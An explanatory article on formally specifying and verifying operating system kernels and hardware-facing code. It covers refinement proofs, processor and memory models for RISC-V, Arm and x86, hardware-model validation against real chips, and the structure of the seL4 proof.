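# Formal Specifications for Operating System Kernels, Drivers and Hardware-Facing Code

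## What a kernel specification says and how code is checked against it

A formal specification is a mathematical statement of what an operating system kernel, device driver or other hardware-facing program must do, precise enough for a machine to check a proof that the code does it. In an early attempt in the late 1970s, a team at UCLA set out to verify a secure version of Unix and finished 90% of its specification but only 20% of its proofs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) published the first complete proof for a general-purpose kernel, seL4, in a paper of the same name. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) proves theorems about xv6, a small teaching version of Unix, at the level of individual machine instructions.

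Mainstream operating systems run to tens of millions of lines of code. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026), a magazine article about the same kernel, cites a public vulnerability list that shows about ten critical exploits a year for Linux. Testing finds some of the bugs behind such exploits. A proof gives a stronger result because it rules out every bug that makes the code depart from its specification, but it covers only those bugs.

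### The kernel and the hardware it controls

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full hardware privilege. It divides memory and processor time among running programs, or processes, and keeps them from damaging one another. The processor enforces this separation with privilege levels. Ordinary programs run in user mode, and if one attempts an instruction reserved for the kernel, the processor stops it and jumps into kernel code. To request something from the kernel, such as more memory, a program makes a system call, which is a controlled jump into the kernel. No comparable barrier protects the machine from the kernel's own mistakes, so a single wrong line of kernel code can compromise the security of every program running on it.

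Memory is divided into pages, usually of 4,096 bytes. A page table, itself stored in memory, maps the addresses a program uses to physical addresses. The kernel keeps a separate table for each process, and a process in user mode can reach only the pages that its own table maps for it. Walking through the table on every access would be slow, so the processor caches recently used entries in the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). When the kernel changes a page table, it must flush the old entries from the TLB, or the processor may keep using them.

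A driver is the code that operates one device, such as a disk or a network card. Devices work at their own pace, and many signal the processor with an interrupt, which makes it suspend the current program and run a handler in the kernel. Fast devices also use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write main memory without the processor. *Dynamic DMA mapping Guide*, by Miller, Henderson and Jelinek in the Linux documentation, explains that DMA does not pass through the processor's virtual memory system. The processor's page tables therefore don't limit which memory a device can access. Some machines have a separate unit, the IOMMU, which translates the addresses a device uses and can confine the device to part of memory.

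### Specifications as state machines

Many checks on kernel code establish a single property, such as that the code never crashes or never reads past the end of an array. A functional specification completely describes what each operation returns and how it changes the state. Code that meets one also has many of these narrower properties. The seL4 project, for example, lists freedom from buffer overflows, null pointer errors and memory leaks among the consequences of its proof. But an allocator that never crashes or overruns an array can still violate its functional specification, for instance by giving the same page to two processes.

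Such a specification is usually a state machine, with a set of possible states and a rule for each operation. The rule takes the current state and the caller's input and gives the return value and the next state. *Verification of a Generative Separation Kernel* (2020) writes this as op(p, a) = (q, b), where the operation is invoked in state p with input a, returns b and leaves the machine in state q. A rule may also permit several outcomes. For example, Klein and colleagues specify the scheduler, which decides what runs next, as a function that picks any runnable thread or the idle thread, and leave the scheduling policy to the code.

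The code is a state machine too, but its states consist of bits, pointers and registers, where the specification has sets and functions. Whoever does the proof has to write down how the two correspond. That link is the abstraction relation, R. (Some authors say "state relation" or "gluing relation".) Refinement holds when every behaviour of the code is also a behaviour that the specification allows, and the standard way to prove it is one step at a time. Write s for a state of the specification and t for a state of the code:

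```
for all s, t, t′:
    if    R(s, t)  and the code can go from t to t′
    then  there is an s′ such that
          the specification can go from s to s′  and  R(s′, t′)
```

The code's step and the specification's step must be the same operation with the same input and the same return value. If R also relates the two starting states, it follows by induction that every run of the code, however long, matches some run of the specification step for step. Anything proved about all reachable states of the specification then carries over, through R, to the code. The specification is much easier to reason about, and in seL4 it was a third of the size of the C code.

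The model must also include user programs. Klein and colleagues let a user step make arbitrary changes to any memory the user can access, so their theorem covers buggy and malicious programs without anyone having to predict what they will do.

### Four pages and two processes

Take a machine with four pages of memory, numbered 0 to 3, and two processes, A and B. The specification's state s assigns to each page one of three values: free, A or B. There is one operation, alloc(p), by which process p asks for a page. It may do either of two things:

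- choose any page i with s(i) = free, return i, and set s(i) to p;
- return an error and change nothing.

The code keeps a four-bit bitmap, `used`, with one bit for each page. It also maintains the page tables of A and B, since the hardware needs them.

```
int alloc(int p) {
    for (int i = 0; i < 4; i++) {
        if ((used & (1 << i)) == 0) {   // bit i is 0
            used |= (1 << i);           // set bit i to 1
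            map_page(p, i);             // add page i to p's page table
            return i;
        }
    }
    return -1;                          // error
}
```

The abstraction relation R(s, t) holds when, for every page i, s(i) = A exactly if A's page table maps page i, and s(i) = B exactly if B's does. R does not include the bitmap `used`, which the code keeps so that it doesn't have to search both page tables. The proof therefore also needs an invariant, a property of the state that every step preserves, to relate the bitmap to the page tables. The invariant is that bit i of `used` is 1 exactly when one of the two page tables maps page i.

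For the proof step, suppose that R and the invariant hold, process A calls alloc, and the loop stops at page i because its bit is 0. By the invariant, neither page table maps page i. By R, s(i) is therefore neither A nor B, so the page is free and the specification permits a step that returns i and sets s(i) to A. R and the invariant must also hold afterwards. The code has added page i to A's table, which matches the new value of s(i), B's table still does not contain it, and no other page has changed on either side, so R holds. Bit i is now 1 and a table maps page i, so the invariant still holds. If the loop finds no zero bit, the code returns −1 and changes nothing, and the specification permits an error. The same argument applies when B calls alloc.

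In the specification, a page has one value, so it cannot belong to both processes. Since R holds after every call, the code can never map one page into both tables. This follows without a direct proof about the C code.

If the programmer forgets the line that sets the bit, the function still compiles, stays inside its array and returns a sensible page, and a test that calls it once will pass. But on an empty machine, alloc(A) and then alloc(B) both return page 0, so each process can overwrite the other's data. The proof fails at the first call, because A's table then maps page 0 while bit 0 is still 0, which violates the invariant. Dropping the invariant would not fix the proof, because without it we cannot infer from "bit i is 0" that page i is free.

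This kind of bookkeeping takes most of the effort in verifying a real kernel. The seL4 scheduler keeps queues that repeat information already stored in the threads, and the proof has to show that the copies agree. Klein and colleagues spent 80% of the effort in the first and harder stage of their proof on invariants. Every kernel operation must preserve each invariant, including operations that seem unrelated to it.

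### Two kinds of checker

The argument about alloc is short enough to check by reading it, but a real kernel needs a program to do the checking. There are two main kinds of checking program.

A proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, checks every step of a proof it is given against the rules of a logic. It can handle any property the logic can express, even over infinitely many states, but somebody must find the proof, including all the invariants. Users have to trust little of the tool itself. In Isabelle, for example, only a small part has to be correct, and the tool can export a proof for a separate, simpler program to check again. It also doesn't matter who wrote the proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had AI agents help write theirs, about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, and did not need to inspect it.

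An SMT solver, such as Z3, decides logical formulas automatically. The programmer still supplies the specification, the abstraction relation and usually the invariant, but no proof steps. A verification tool turns the refinement condition into a formula and uses the solver to search for a counterexample, meaning values of s, t and t′ that make the premises true and the conclusion false. If no such values exist, the step is proved. The code state in the page example is only twelve bits (four for the bitmap and four for each page table), so the search is trivial. For the version with the missing line, Z3 would return something like "empty machine, alloc(A)", which gives a starting state and a call that trigger the bug.

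*OSVBench* (2025), a benchmark for specifications written by language models, uses a verifier that works this way on a real kernel. The verifier executes the compiled code symbolically, with unknowns in place of concrete inputs, and uses Z3 to compare each state change with the one in the specification. When the two differ, either the kernel has a bug or the specification describes the system call incorrectly, and a person has to work out which.

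Solvers become less dependable as formulas grow. *OSVAuto* (2024), which presents a tool for proofs about kernel specifications, reports that existing automatic provers are unstable on such goals and usually give no counterexample when they fail, so the programmer cannot tell a false claim from a hard one. Using a solver also means trusting a large, heavily optimised program when it reports that no counterexample exists. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, Z3 and a similar solver do not give the same assurance as Isabelle, though the project still uses them, together with proof assistants, to connect its C code to the compiled binary.

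### The statement and the hardware model

The page specification above permits an error at any time, so an allocator whose whole body is `return -1;` refines it, with a one-line proof. Permitting an error only when no page is free fixes this. The original code still refines the corrected specification, because if all four bits are 1, the invariant puts every page in some table, and by R none is free. Another gap appears if we add an operation free(p, i), which removes page i from p's table and clears its bit. The specification doesn't cover the contents of pages, so the refinement proof still succeeds if the code passes a page from A to B with A's passwords in it.

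Klein and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not guarantee that the specification describes what the user expects. Heiser adds that it never could, because expectations are informal. People can still prove further properties of the specification itself, such as that one program cannot alter another's data without authorisation, and try it out. The seL4 developers still run tests on verified code, partly to confirm that the specified interface is the one they meant. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved a theorem about which console output xv6 is allowed to produce. A kernel that printed nothing would also satisfy the theorem, so they point out that anyone can run xv6 in an emulator and see that it responds.

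A proof about systems code also depends on a hardware model, the formal description of the processor, memory and devices. The model behind the page example is very crude and treats alloc as a single uninterrupted step. On a machine with two processor cores, A and B can call alloc at the same moment, and both calls can find bit 1 clear before either sets it. The proof is still valid for the model, but the real machine gives out page 1 twice. The new free operation can also fail on real hardware. Unless the code flushes the old TLB entry, A can keep writing to a page that now belongs to B, and a model without a TLB cannot expose the error. A disk that is still writing to the page by DMA does the same damage.

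Kaashoek and Zeldovich include all of this in their model, in which cores, devices and page-table lookups interleave at the level of single memory accesses. They used the official RISC-V model for the processor and, while working on the kernel's correctness proof, found a bug in it that had gone unnoticed.

The trusted base is everything that must be right for the theorem to hold of the real machine but that the proof does not check. For Klein and colleagues in 2009, it included the C compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code, cache management and the hardware. Kaashoek and Zeldovich removed the compiler and the start-up code from this list by proving their theorem about the bytes of the compiled kernel, starting from power-on. They still have to trust Rocq, their model of the machine, and the match between that model and any actual chip.

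## Models of Arm, x86 and RISC-V processors and their memory

An architecture is a published contract that defines the instructions, registers and memory rules that software may rely on. The same kernel can run on many different chips because they implement the same architecture. Most PCs and servers use x86, nearly all phones use Arm, and RISC-V is a newer architecture that a nonprofit foundation controls and anyone may implement. The processor part of a hardware model is a formal version of one of these contracts. It is normally based on the architecture manual, which mixes prose with pseudocode and can be very long. Arm's chapter on virtual memory alone is 166 pages.

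### From the manual to a formal model

Arm writes its pseudocode in its own language, ASL, which is precise enough for a program to process. In *ISA Semantics for ARMv8-A, RISC-V, and CHERI-MIPS* (2019), Armstrong, Bauereiss and colleagues automatically translated Arm's internal ASL definitions into Sail, a language for describing instruction sets. They tested one variant of the translation on Arm's validation suite. Their models cover enough of each architecture to boot an operating system (Linux, FreeBSD or seL4, depending on the model).

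Sail code looks much like the pseudocode in a manual, but it has an exact meaning and a type checker. According to the *Sail RISC-V* documentation, the tool can generate an emulator, pieces of a manual, and definitions for Isabelle, Rocq and Lean from one Sail source. The processor definition used in a proof and the emulator used for testing can therefore come from the same source. RISC-V International, the foundation that oversees the architecture, has adopted the Sail model as its official one.

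The Rocq definitions that Sail generates are long. The statement of Kaashoek and Zeldovich's xv6 console theorem depends on about 21,000 lines from the Sail processor model and only about 3,000 from their own models of shared memory and devices. In 2021, *Flexible Instruction-Set Semantics via Type Classes* presented a separate RISC-V model, explaining that Sail's Rocq output was too verbose for interactive proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used that output directly, with AI agents to do the tedious stepping through the definitions.

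Someone writing a model by hand may misread the manual. *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V* (2026) presents a new Rocq model with 131 machine-checked lemmas about individual instructions, but the official RISC-V test suites still caught misreadings. Lemmas can't reliably catch these because the person who misread the manual also writes the lemmas and can repeat the mistake in them.

Goel, Hunt and Kaufmann built the x86 model x86isa in ACL2, a theorem prover whose definitions also run as programs. Goel used it to verify a system-level program with paging enabled. The proof covered page-table walks, but only for sequential code. The documentation in *package sail* lists a Sail version that a tool translated from x86isa.

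The size of x86 makes this harder. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a new Lean model of 64-bit x86 programs in user mode. The standard C library on Linux chooses a version of its string comparison function to suit the processor. On the machine the project targeted, that version has 316 instructions, including vector instructions from the AVX-512 extension. The equivalent function in a smaller library, compiled for RISC-V, has 14. Some of the difference comes from the library, not the architecture, but an x86 model must define all of those vector instructions before anyone can prove anything about the program. Leip's theorem also assumes one specific processor, since the library could choose different code on another.

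### One load instruction, step by step

The RISC-V instruction `ld a0, 8(sp)` loads eight bytes into register a0 from the address 8 bytes above the one in register sp. A simple model treats this as one step, a0 := memory[sp + 8]. The Sail model, running with the three-level page tables that xv6 uses, breaks it up roughly as follows:

1. Check for a pending interrupt. If the core must take one, jump to the handler instead.
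2. Translate the program counter, which holds the virtual address of the instruction. Look in the TLB first. If the page is not there, walk the page table, which takes one memory read per level, and check that the final entry permits execution.
3. Fetch the instruction's bytes from the resulting physical address.
4. Decode the bytes as a load, with a0 as destination and sp as base.
5. Read sp, add 8, and translate the sum in the same way, this time checking for permission to read.
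6. Read eight bytes of data from the second physical address.
7. Write them to a0 and move the program counter to the next instruction.

When the TLB is empty, an instruction that loads one value makes at least eight memory reads. Address translation can also write to memory, because on some machines the hardware sets a page-table entry's accessed bit when a program uses the page and its dirty bit when a program writes to the page. Arm processors that run several operating systems under a hypervisor translate every address in two stages, so each access can take up to 24 page-table reads.

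"Sub-instruction" detail means the model exposes these steps separately, so in the xv6 proof other cores and devices can act between them. For example, core 1 can change a page table after core 0 translates the instruction's address but before core 0 translates the data's address. A model with one step per instruction cannot express this interleaving.

To avoid reasoning about all seven steps for every instruction in a kernel, Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved a statement about each step once. One is that the result of the Sail function `translateAddr` agrees with the kernel's intended mapping. They combined these statements into one for each instruction, so most of the kernel proof can ignore the TLB.

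### Which values another core may read

The memory model, the rules for which values one core may read while others write, comes on top of all this. The classic example is the store-buffering test, in which two cores share variables x and y, both initially 0:

```
core 0            core 1
x = 1             y = 1
r0 = y            r1 = x
```

Under sequential consistency, the simplest memory model, all the cores' instructions are interleaved in a single order that preserves each core's program order, and every load returns the value most recently stored to its address. Suppose x and y start at 0. Core 0 stores 1 to x and then loads y into r0, while core 1 stores 1 to y and then loads x into r1. If r0 = 0, core 0 loaded y before core 1 stored to it. Core 0's store to x came before that load, and core 1's load of x came after that store to y, so r1 = 1. By the same argument, r1 = 0 implies r0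 = 1. The possible results for (r0, r1) are therefore (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1).

When two cores each set their own flag from 0 to 1 and then read the other's, sequential consistency allows the reads to return (0, 1), (1, 0) or (1, 1). The memory models of x86, Arm and RISC-V allow all three and also (0, 0), so a lock built this way can let both cores enter at once.

The standard formal model of x86 memory, x86-TSO (total store order), explains the extra result with a store buffer, a queue between each core and memory. A store enters its core's buffer and reaches memory later. A load returns the newest value for its address in its core's buffer, or the value in memory if the buffer has none. In the test, each core buffers its store, then loads the other variable from memory and gets 0 before either buffer drains. A fence instruction between the store and the load on each core forces the buffer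 to drain before the load, which rules out (0, 0).

This is an operational account, meaning an abstract machine that runs step by step. Kaashoek and Zeldovich use another, in which memory is a log of all writes in order and each core has a timestamp, which is a position in that log. A load may return the value that its address had at any position from the timestamp onwards, except that a core always reads its own writes and never goes back to an older value of an address that it has already read. A fence between a store and a later load moves the core's timestamp up to its own latest write. In the test above, one core's store comes second in the log. With such fences, that core's later load must return the value written by the first store, so (0, 0) is impossible.

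An axiomatic account has no machine. It treats a finished execution as a graph of loads and stores and gives a condition, the consistency predicate, that the graph must satisfy. As *Relational Models of Microarchitectures for Formal Security Analyses* (2021) puts it, the candidate executions that pass are the meaning of the program. For the result (0, 0), the graph has these edges:

```
core 0: x = 1    →  core 0: r0 = y     program order
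core 0: r0 = y   →  core 1: y = 1      the load missed this store
core 1: y = 1    →  core 1: r1 = x     program order
core 1: r1 = x   →  core 0: x = 1      the load missed this store
```

The edges form a cycle. Sequential consistency forbids every cycle made of program-order edges, edges from a store to a load that reads it, edges between successive stores to one address, and "missed" edges like the two above. x86-TSO drops the program-order edges from a store to a later load of a different address, so this cycle disappears and the result is allowed.

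Arm and RISC-V keep still fewer of the program-order edges. On both, instructions may run out of order unless dependencies, barriers or other synchronisation prevent it (Liu, Hammond and colleagues, 2026, *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming on Relaxed Hardware Architectures*). Two more tests show the difference. In message passing, core 0 stores some data and then sets a flag, while core 1 loads the flag and then the data. The test is whether core 1 can read the new flag but the old data. In load buffering, each core loads one variable and then stores 1 to the other, and the test is whether both loads can return 1. The table gives the answers for code without fences or dependencies. RVWMO is RISC-V's standard memory model.

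| Result | Sequential consistency | x86-TSO | Model in the xv6 proof | Arm | RVWMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store buffering: both loads return 0 | forbidden | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Message passing: new flag, old data | forbidden | forbidden | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Load buffering: both loads return 1 | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | allowed | allowed |

Message passing occurs in xv6. The first core to start initialises the kernel's data and then sets the variable `started` to 1, which the other cores poll. The proof has to show that a core that reads 1 from `started` will also read the initialised data.

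The memory model in the xv6 proof is stricter than RVWMO, which also lets a core's stores take effect out of order. If core 1 in the message-passing test has a fence between its loads, the xv6 model forbids the stale result, but RVWMO still allows it. RISC-V also defines an optional extension, Ztso, for chips that guarantee total store order, and the xv6 model allows everything that x86-TSO does. However, the xv6 theorem does not cover chips that reorder their stores, even though such chips can conform to the RISC-V architecture.

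### Page tables that change during a walk

In the tests above, an address always refers to the same memory. A kernel, however, changes the page tables while other cores are using them, so a page-table walk on one core can race with a write on another. Simner, Armstrong and colleagues (2022), in *Relaxed virtual memory in Armv8-A (extended version)*, were the first to work out in detail what Arm allows here. Earlier proofs about kernels and hypervisors had made large simplifying assumptions. The seL4 proof, for example, covered a single-threaded kernel and assumed correct TLB management.

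Arm's chief architect was a co-author. For some questions, Arm had only a tentative answer or its documentation gave none. The group wrote 119 litmus tests (tiny concurrent programs) to make the questions precise.

Two rules about caching page-table entries determine most of what a kernel has to do. A core may cache any valid entry at any moment, even for an address that no program has used, because processors prefetch and speculate. It must never cache an invalid entry, which marks an address as unmapped.

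Adding a mapping is fairly easy because no TLB can hold an old version of it. The kernel writes the new entry and then executes a DSB, a barrier that makes the write visible to later page-table walks. Older chips also need an ISB, which restarts any later instructions that have already begun with the old translation. To add a whole lower-level table, the kernel fills in the table, executes a barrier, and then links the table into the level above. This works because the architecture requires a walk to read the levels in order.

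Changing a valid entry is much harder. Suppose that a kernel wants a virtual address that currently maps to page 1 to map to page 2, so that it can give page 1 to another process. For many such changes, Arm requires a sequence called break-before-make:

1. Overwrite the old entry with an invalid one.
2. Execute a DSB, so that the invalid entry is visible to every core.
3. Execute a TLBI, an instruction that removes cached copies of the old entry, in the form that applies to all the cores concerned.
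4. Execute another DSB, which waits until the TLBI has finished.
5. Write the new entry, with the barriers that any new mapping needs.

If the TLBI came before the first DSB, another core could speculatively walk the page tables just after the flush, read the old entry from memory and cache it again. If the kernel reused page 1 before step 4 completed, a core could still reach it through a stale entry.

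Skipping the sequence can leave a stale mapping in place. In some cases the hardware may also use a mixture of the old and new entries, and according to Arm's manual, the ordinary guarantees for memory may fail. A model for ordinary programs could allow any behavior after such an error, but a hypervisor's guest could make the error on purpose. Simner and colleagues therefore argue that the damage must be limited to what that guest could already access. Their executable model detects the error but does not simulate its effects.

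Simner and colleagues proved that if the page tables stay fixed and never map two virtual addresses to the same physical one, their model gives the same results as the earlier model for user programs, so application programmers don't need the newer model in that case. *ArchSem* (Pérami, Bauereiss and colleagues, 2026) combines models of Arm's instructions with models of its concurrency, and proves that one configuration of Arm provides a virtual memory abstraction.

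Simner and colleagues left out some features, including the accessed and dirty bits that hardware writes into page tables. The official RISC-V model had a bug in its handling of these bits.

### Models that are too strict or too loose

A theorem about a kernel covers every behaviour that the processor model allows, so it applies to a real machine only if the model allows everything the machine can do. If the model is too strict and omits some real behaviour, a kernel can be proved correct and still fail on a chip. A model that is too loose allows behaviour that no chip shows. Theorems about it still hold for the chip, but a correct kernel may be impossible to verify, or its developers may have to add fences and flushes that it doesn't need.

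People notice that a model is too loose when it gets in the way of a proof, but a model that is too strict causes no trouble during the proof, so they have to compare it with hardware to find the error.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich found the bug in the accessed and dirty bits because they could not finish a proof that the page table and the TLB stay consistent. In the Sail model, a core that needed to set one of these bits wrote the whole entry back to memory without checking that it was still valid. If core 0 read a valid entry during a walk and core 1 then cleared that entry to free the page, core 0 could write back its copy with the accessed bit set and restore the mapping that core 1 had removed. The maintainers agreed that this was a bug, and the fix makes the check and the write a single atomic operation. Running test programs on the emulator that Sail generates would not have exposed the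 race, because the race needs a second core and the emulator runs only one instruction stream.

To find out that a model is too strict, you need something to compare it with. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026), in *Escaping the Quicksand*, call a specification "executable as a test oracle" if it can be used to compute whether an observed behaviour is allowed. People have validated memory models this way for years. For example, *A high-level operational semantics for hardware weak memory models* (2018) compares its model with more than 18,000 litmus test results.

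Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote 77 tests and ran them on up to three implementations: QEMU, a software emulator of a whole computer; a StarFive VisionFive 2 board, which contains a real RISC-V chip; and CVA6, a processor design that they ran in a simulator. Each test is a short piece of assembly code that leaves its results in one page of memory. For every page of results observed, they had to prove in Rocq that the model can produce it. The proof must give an explicit schedule, such as which core acted when, that leads to that result. If the model gives no meaning to an operation, the test counts as a pass, because the kernel proof separately shows that xv6 never performs it.

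The tests revealed 35 discrepancies. Many were in the models of devices, and others were harmless differences in the values that registers hold at power-on. Two were serious gaps in the model of memory:

- The authors' first model was sequentially consistent. QEMU, running on an x86 machine, produced results that no interleaving could explain, and they replaced the model with the log described above.
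- On the StarFive board, a program that modified its own code kept executing the old instructions until it ran `fence.i`, which makes instruction fetches take account of earlier writes. QEMU never showed this behaviour. The model now gives each core a second timestamp for instruction fetches.

The second change matters because a kernel loads new programs into recycled pages. xv6 lacked a `fence.i` before its return to user code, so a core could have run leftover instructions from the page's previous owner. If the model had kept instruction fetches consistent with memory, the proof would have succeeded despite the bug.

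Another discrepancy between the Sail model and QEMU remains. The Sail model's TLB has exactly 64 entries, and a page's address determines the one slot it can use. In one test, the model had to evict an entry and walk the page table again, while QEMU kept the entry. The model is too strict. A kernel might unmap page P without flushing the TLB and then touch page Q, which happens to use the same slot. In the model, this evicts the stale entry for P, so one could prove that the kernel is safe. A real chip with a larger TLB could keep the entry, and a program could go on using page P. The xv6 proof maintains an invariant that the TLB agrees with the page table, which does not appear to depend on such evictions, but the theorem covers only the 64-entry design. Kaashoek and Zeldovich would prefer a model whose TLB may keep or drop entries freely, as in the Arm work, but left that change out of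 their project.

A discrepancy also doesn't show which side is wrong. On RISC-V, either the hardware updates the accessed and dirty bits, or the processor traps into the kernel, which updates them. The specification says that a machine starts in the second mode, and that the kernel must set a bit called ADUE to select the first. QEMU starts in the first mode, for backward compatibility. The developers of xv6 had tested it only on QEMU and never set the bit, so on a machine that follows the specification, the kernel would have received traps that it had no code to handle. The proof exposed this because it had to account for a possible trap on every memory access. The fix was to set ADUE in the boot code. A proof that used a model built to match QEMU would have missed the bug.

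Translating a correct Sail model into a proof assistant can introduce errors. In Sail, the expression "A and B" does not evaluate B if A is false. The Lean code that the Sail tool generated always evaluated both, including any side effects of B, such as a change to a register. An AI agent found this bug while porting the xv6 proofs from Rocq to Lean, and the tool was then corrected. The Rocq version did not have the bug, but the program that generates it is also part of the trusted base of the xv6 theorem.

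Conformance tests only sample a chip's behavior, and a rare race may never occur during testing. A proof about the chip's design would cover every case. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) gives such a proof for a small RISC-V core with extra memory protection, using the core's Sail model as the specification. Sail had no standard connection to the model-checking tools hardware engineers use, so the project had to build one.

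## The seL4 specification and its refinement proof

seL4 is a microkernel. It provides a few mechanisms, such as threads, address spaces, message passing and access control, and leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to programs that run in user mode. Its proof connects four descriptions of the same kernel:

- The abstract specification defines what each kernel operation does. People wrote it by hand in Isabelle/HOL, the version of the Isabelle proof assistant that uses higher-order logic.
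- The executable specification, also in Isabelle, defines how the kernel does it, with concrete data structures and algorithms. A tool generates it from a prototype of the kernel in Haskell, a functional programming language.
- The C code is the kernel that people compile and use. Programmers wrote it by hand, following the prototype.
- The binary is the machine code that the compiler produces from the C.

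Each description refines the one above it, so the binary refines the abstract specification. The refinement proof from C to the binary covers only some versions of the kernel.

### Capabilities

A program needs a capability for almost everything it asks of seL4. A capability is a token that refers to one kernel object, such as a thread, a page table or a frame (a page of physical memory), and carries certain rights over it. Programs cannot forge capabilities, because the kernel stores them in its own memory. A program refers to a capability by the number of the slot that holds it, much as a Unix program refers to an open file by number. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, count six system calls, all of which require a capability except the one that gives up the processor.

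Capabilities also govern memory. When the machine starts, the kernel gives the first user process capabilities for all free memory, called untyped memory. To create a thread, a program must ask the kernel to retype part of the untyped memory it holds into a thread object. A program can derive further capabilities from one it holds, with the same or fewer rights, and pass them on. The kernel records these derivations in a tree, so the owner of the original can revoke everything derived from it.

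### Mapping a page at each level

Suppose a program holds one capability for a frame and another for the page table at the root of its address space. It wants the frame to appear at virtual address v, with permission to read and write. To do this, it sends a message to the frame capability. In the abstract specification for 64-bit RISC-V, the kernel's response is roughly as follows:

1. Look up the two capabilities in the program's slots. Return an error if either is missing or of the wrong kind.
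2. Return an error if v is not aligned to the size of the frame or lies in the kernel's part of the address space.
3. Find the page-table entry for v. Return an error if a lower-level table is missing or the entry is in use for something else.
4. Reduce the requested rights to those that the frame capability grants. A read-only capability gives a read-only mapping.
5. Record in the frame capability that it is mapped at v in this address space.
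6. Write the page-table entry and flush the TLB.

The kernel then runs its scheduler and returns to user mode. The abstract specification defines everything a user program can see, including how the program encodes arguments in registers and which error it gets. The specification models the kernel's internal state with simple mathematical objects. For example, it models a page table as a function from an index to an entry, and the derivation tree as a tree.

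Cock, Klein and Sewell (2008) describe the framework behind these definitions. Each operation takes a state and returns a set of possible outcomes and a flag that is true if the operation can fail. Each outcome is a pair of a result and a next state. Mapping a page has one outcome for a given state and input. The 2009 abstract scheduler has one outcome for each runnable thread and one for the idle thread. A kernel that always ran the idle thread would therefore refine the abstract scheduler.

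The executable specification removes this freedom. Its scheduler takes the first thread from the highest-priority non-empty queue, and the proof has to show that this choice is one of the outcomes above. Most other operations change in how they represent data. The derivation tree becomes a doubly linked list that runs through the capability slots, with a little extra information about levels. Step 5 now has to update a capability without damaging the links next to it, and the proof has to show that the list still represents the same tree.

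The Haskell prototype behind this level let kernel developers try the design early. They linked it to a hardware simulator derived from QEMU and ran part of an embedded operating system on it. The theorem does not depend on the prototype or its translation into Isabelle being correct, because the proof is about the translated definitions and the C code, not the Haskell program.

Klein and colleagues say they rewrote the kernel in C because Haskell needs a runtime system much larger than seL4 itself, its garbage collector is unsuitable for real-time use, and C allows low-level optimisation. In C, a capability is two packed machine words, and a page-table entry is a single word with bit fields for the address and permissions. A parser translates the preprocessed source file into Isabelle, giving every statement an exact meaning. Where the C standard leaves behaviour undefined, as for a null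 pointer dereference, the parser inserts a check, and the proof must show that the check never fails.

The compiler could still turn correct C into wrong machine code. A separate toolchain therefore checks each compiled kernel, a technique known as translation validation. It works function by function:

1. It converts the formal meaning of the C function into a graph of simple operations.
2. It converts the machine code into a graph of the same kind, using a formal model of the processor's instructions in another proof assistant, HOL4.
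3. It uses the SMT solvers Z3 and Sonolar to check that, from the same inputs, the two graphs produce the same results and the same changes to memory.

For the function that writes the page-table entry, this means the instructions store the same value at the same address as the C code. Nobody has to trust the compiler, or even show that the Isabelle version of C agrees with the C standard. Klein, Andronick and colleagues point out in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that if a compiler defect matched the Isabelle version of C, the validation would succeed, and the rest of the proof would show that the kernel still meets its specification. Usually the validation would fail, and the developers would have to fix or work around the defect.

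### The proof and its invariants

The proof in Isabelle works one function at a time. Let f be a function in the abstract specification and g its counterpart in the executable specification. The central statement is the refinement condition for a single step, with R again the abstraction relation, plus preconditions P and P′ and a guarantee against failure:

```
for all s, t with R(s, t), P(s) and P′(t), where f does not fail in s:
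    g does not fail in t, and
    for every outcome (b, t′) of g in t
        there is an outcome (a, s′) of f in s
        such that a matches b and R(s′, t′)
```

A separate proof shows that f never fails in any state the kernel can reach, so g never fails either. To prove the statement for the whole map operation, one proves it for the lookups, the checks and the two writes, then combines the results. This works only if each piece leaves the kernel in a state that satisfies the next piece's preconditions, most of which are invariants.

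Some invariants are simple, such as the rules that kernel objects never overlap in memory and that a thread queue's links are correct in both directions. Others require each reference to lead to an object of the expected type. The hardest connect capabilities to the rest of the state.

The map operation depends on one of these invariants: if a user's page table maps a frame, some capability for that frame must record the address space and the address. When the kernel later deletes that capability, it uses the record to clear the right entry. Without the record, the kernel could take the frame back and retype it into a thread object while a program could still write to it. Step 5 comes before step 6, so the invariant holds even between the two writes. A capability may record a mapping that no longer exists. Each capability records only one mapping, so a program that wants the frame at two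 addresses must first copy the capability.

Retyping depends on more of these invariants. Before the kernel reuses a block of untyped memory, nothing anywhere may still refer to an object in it. Searching the whole kernel state would be slow, so the code only checks whether the untyped capability has any descendants in the derivation tree. The proof gets from this local check to the global conclusion in three steps:

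1. Every capability for an object in the block is a descendant of the untyped capability, so if there are no descendants, there are no such capabilities.
2. If any kernel structure refers to an object, at least one capability for that object exists.
3. So no kernel structure refers to an object in the block.

Every operation must preserve every invariant, so even waking a thread requires a proof that it does not break the derivation tree. Invariants proved for the executable specification transfer to the C code through the abstraction relation, and the C step needs few new invariants.

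### A kernel designed for proof

Klein and colleagues changed the kernel's design to keep such proofs manageable. The biggest change was to make seL4 handle one event at a time on a single kernel stack, with interrupts disabled almost throughout. If the kernel could pause between writing a page-table entry and flushing the TLB, any other operation might run during the pause, and each would need a proof that it works correctly with a half-finished mapping.

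Disabling interrupts completely would have made some of them wait for an unbounded time, because deleting an object can require a lot of cleanup. The code therefore polls for waiting interrupts at chosen points in such work. If it finds one, the kernel abandons the current call, returns to the boundary with user mode, and handles the interrupt as a new event. It then restarts the original call from the beginning and repeats all its checks. The kernel stores the progress of a deletion in the last remaining capability for the object, which the developers call a zombie capability, so that a restarted deletion can continue from where it stopped. The abstract specification allows the kernel either to stop or to continue at a polling point.

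Moving drivers to user mode removes most of the other concurrency from the kernel. The kernel also never has to handle its own page faults, because a fixed region of every address space maps all the memory it might use. The proof includes an invariant that this mapping is always present.

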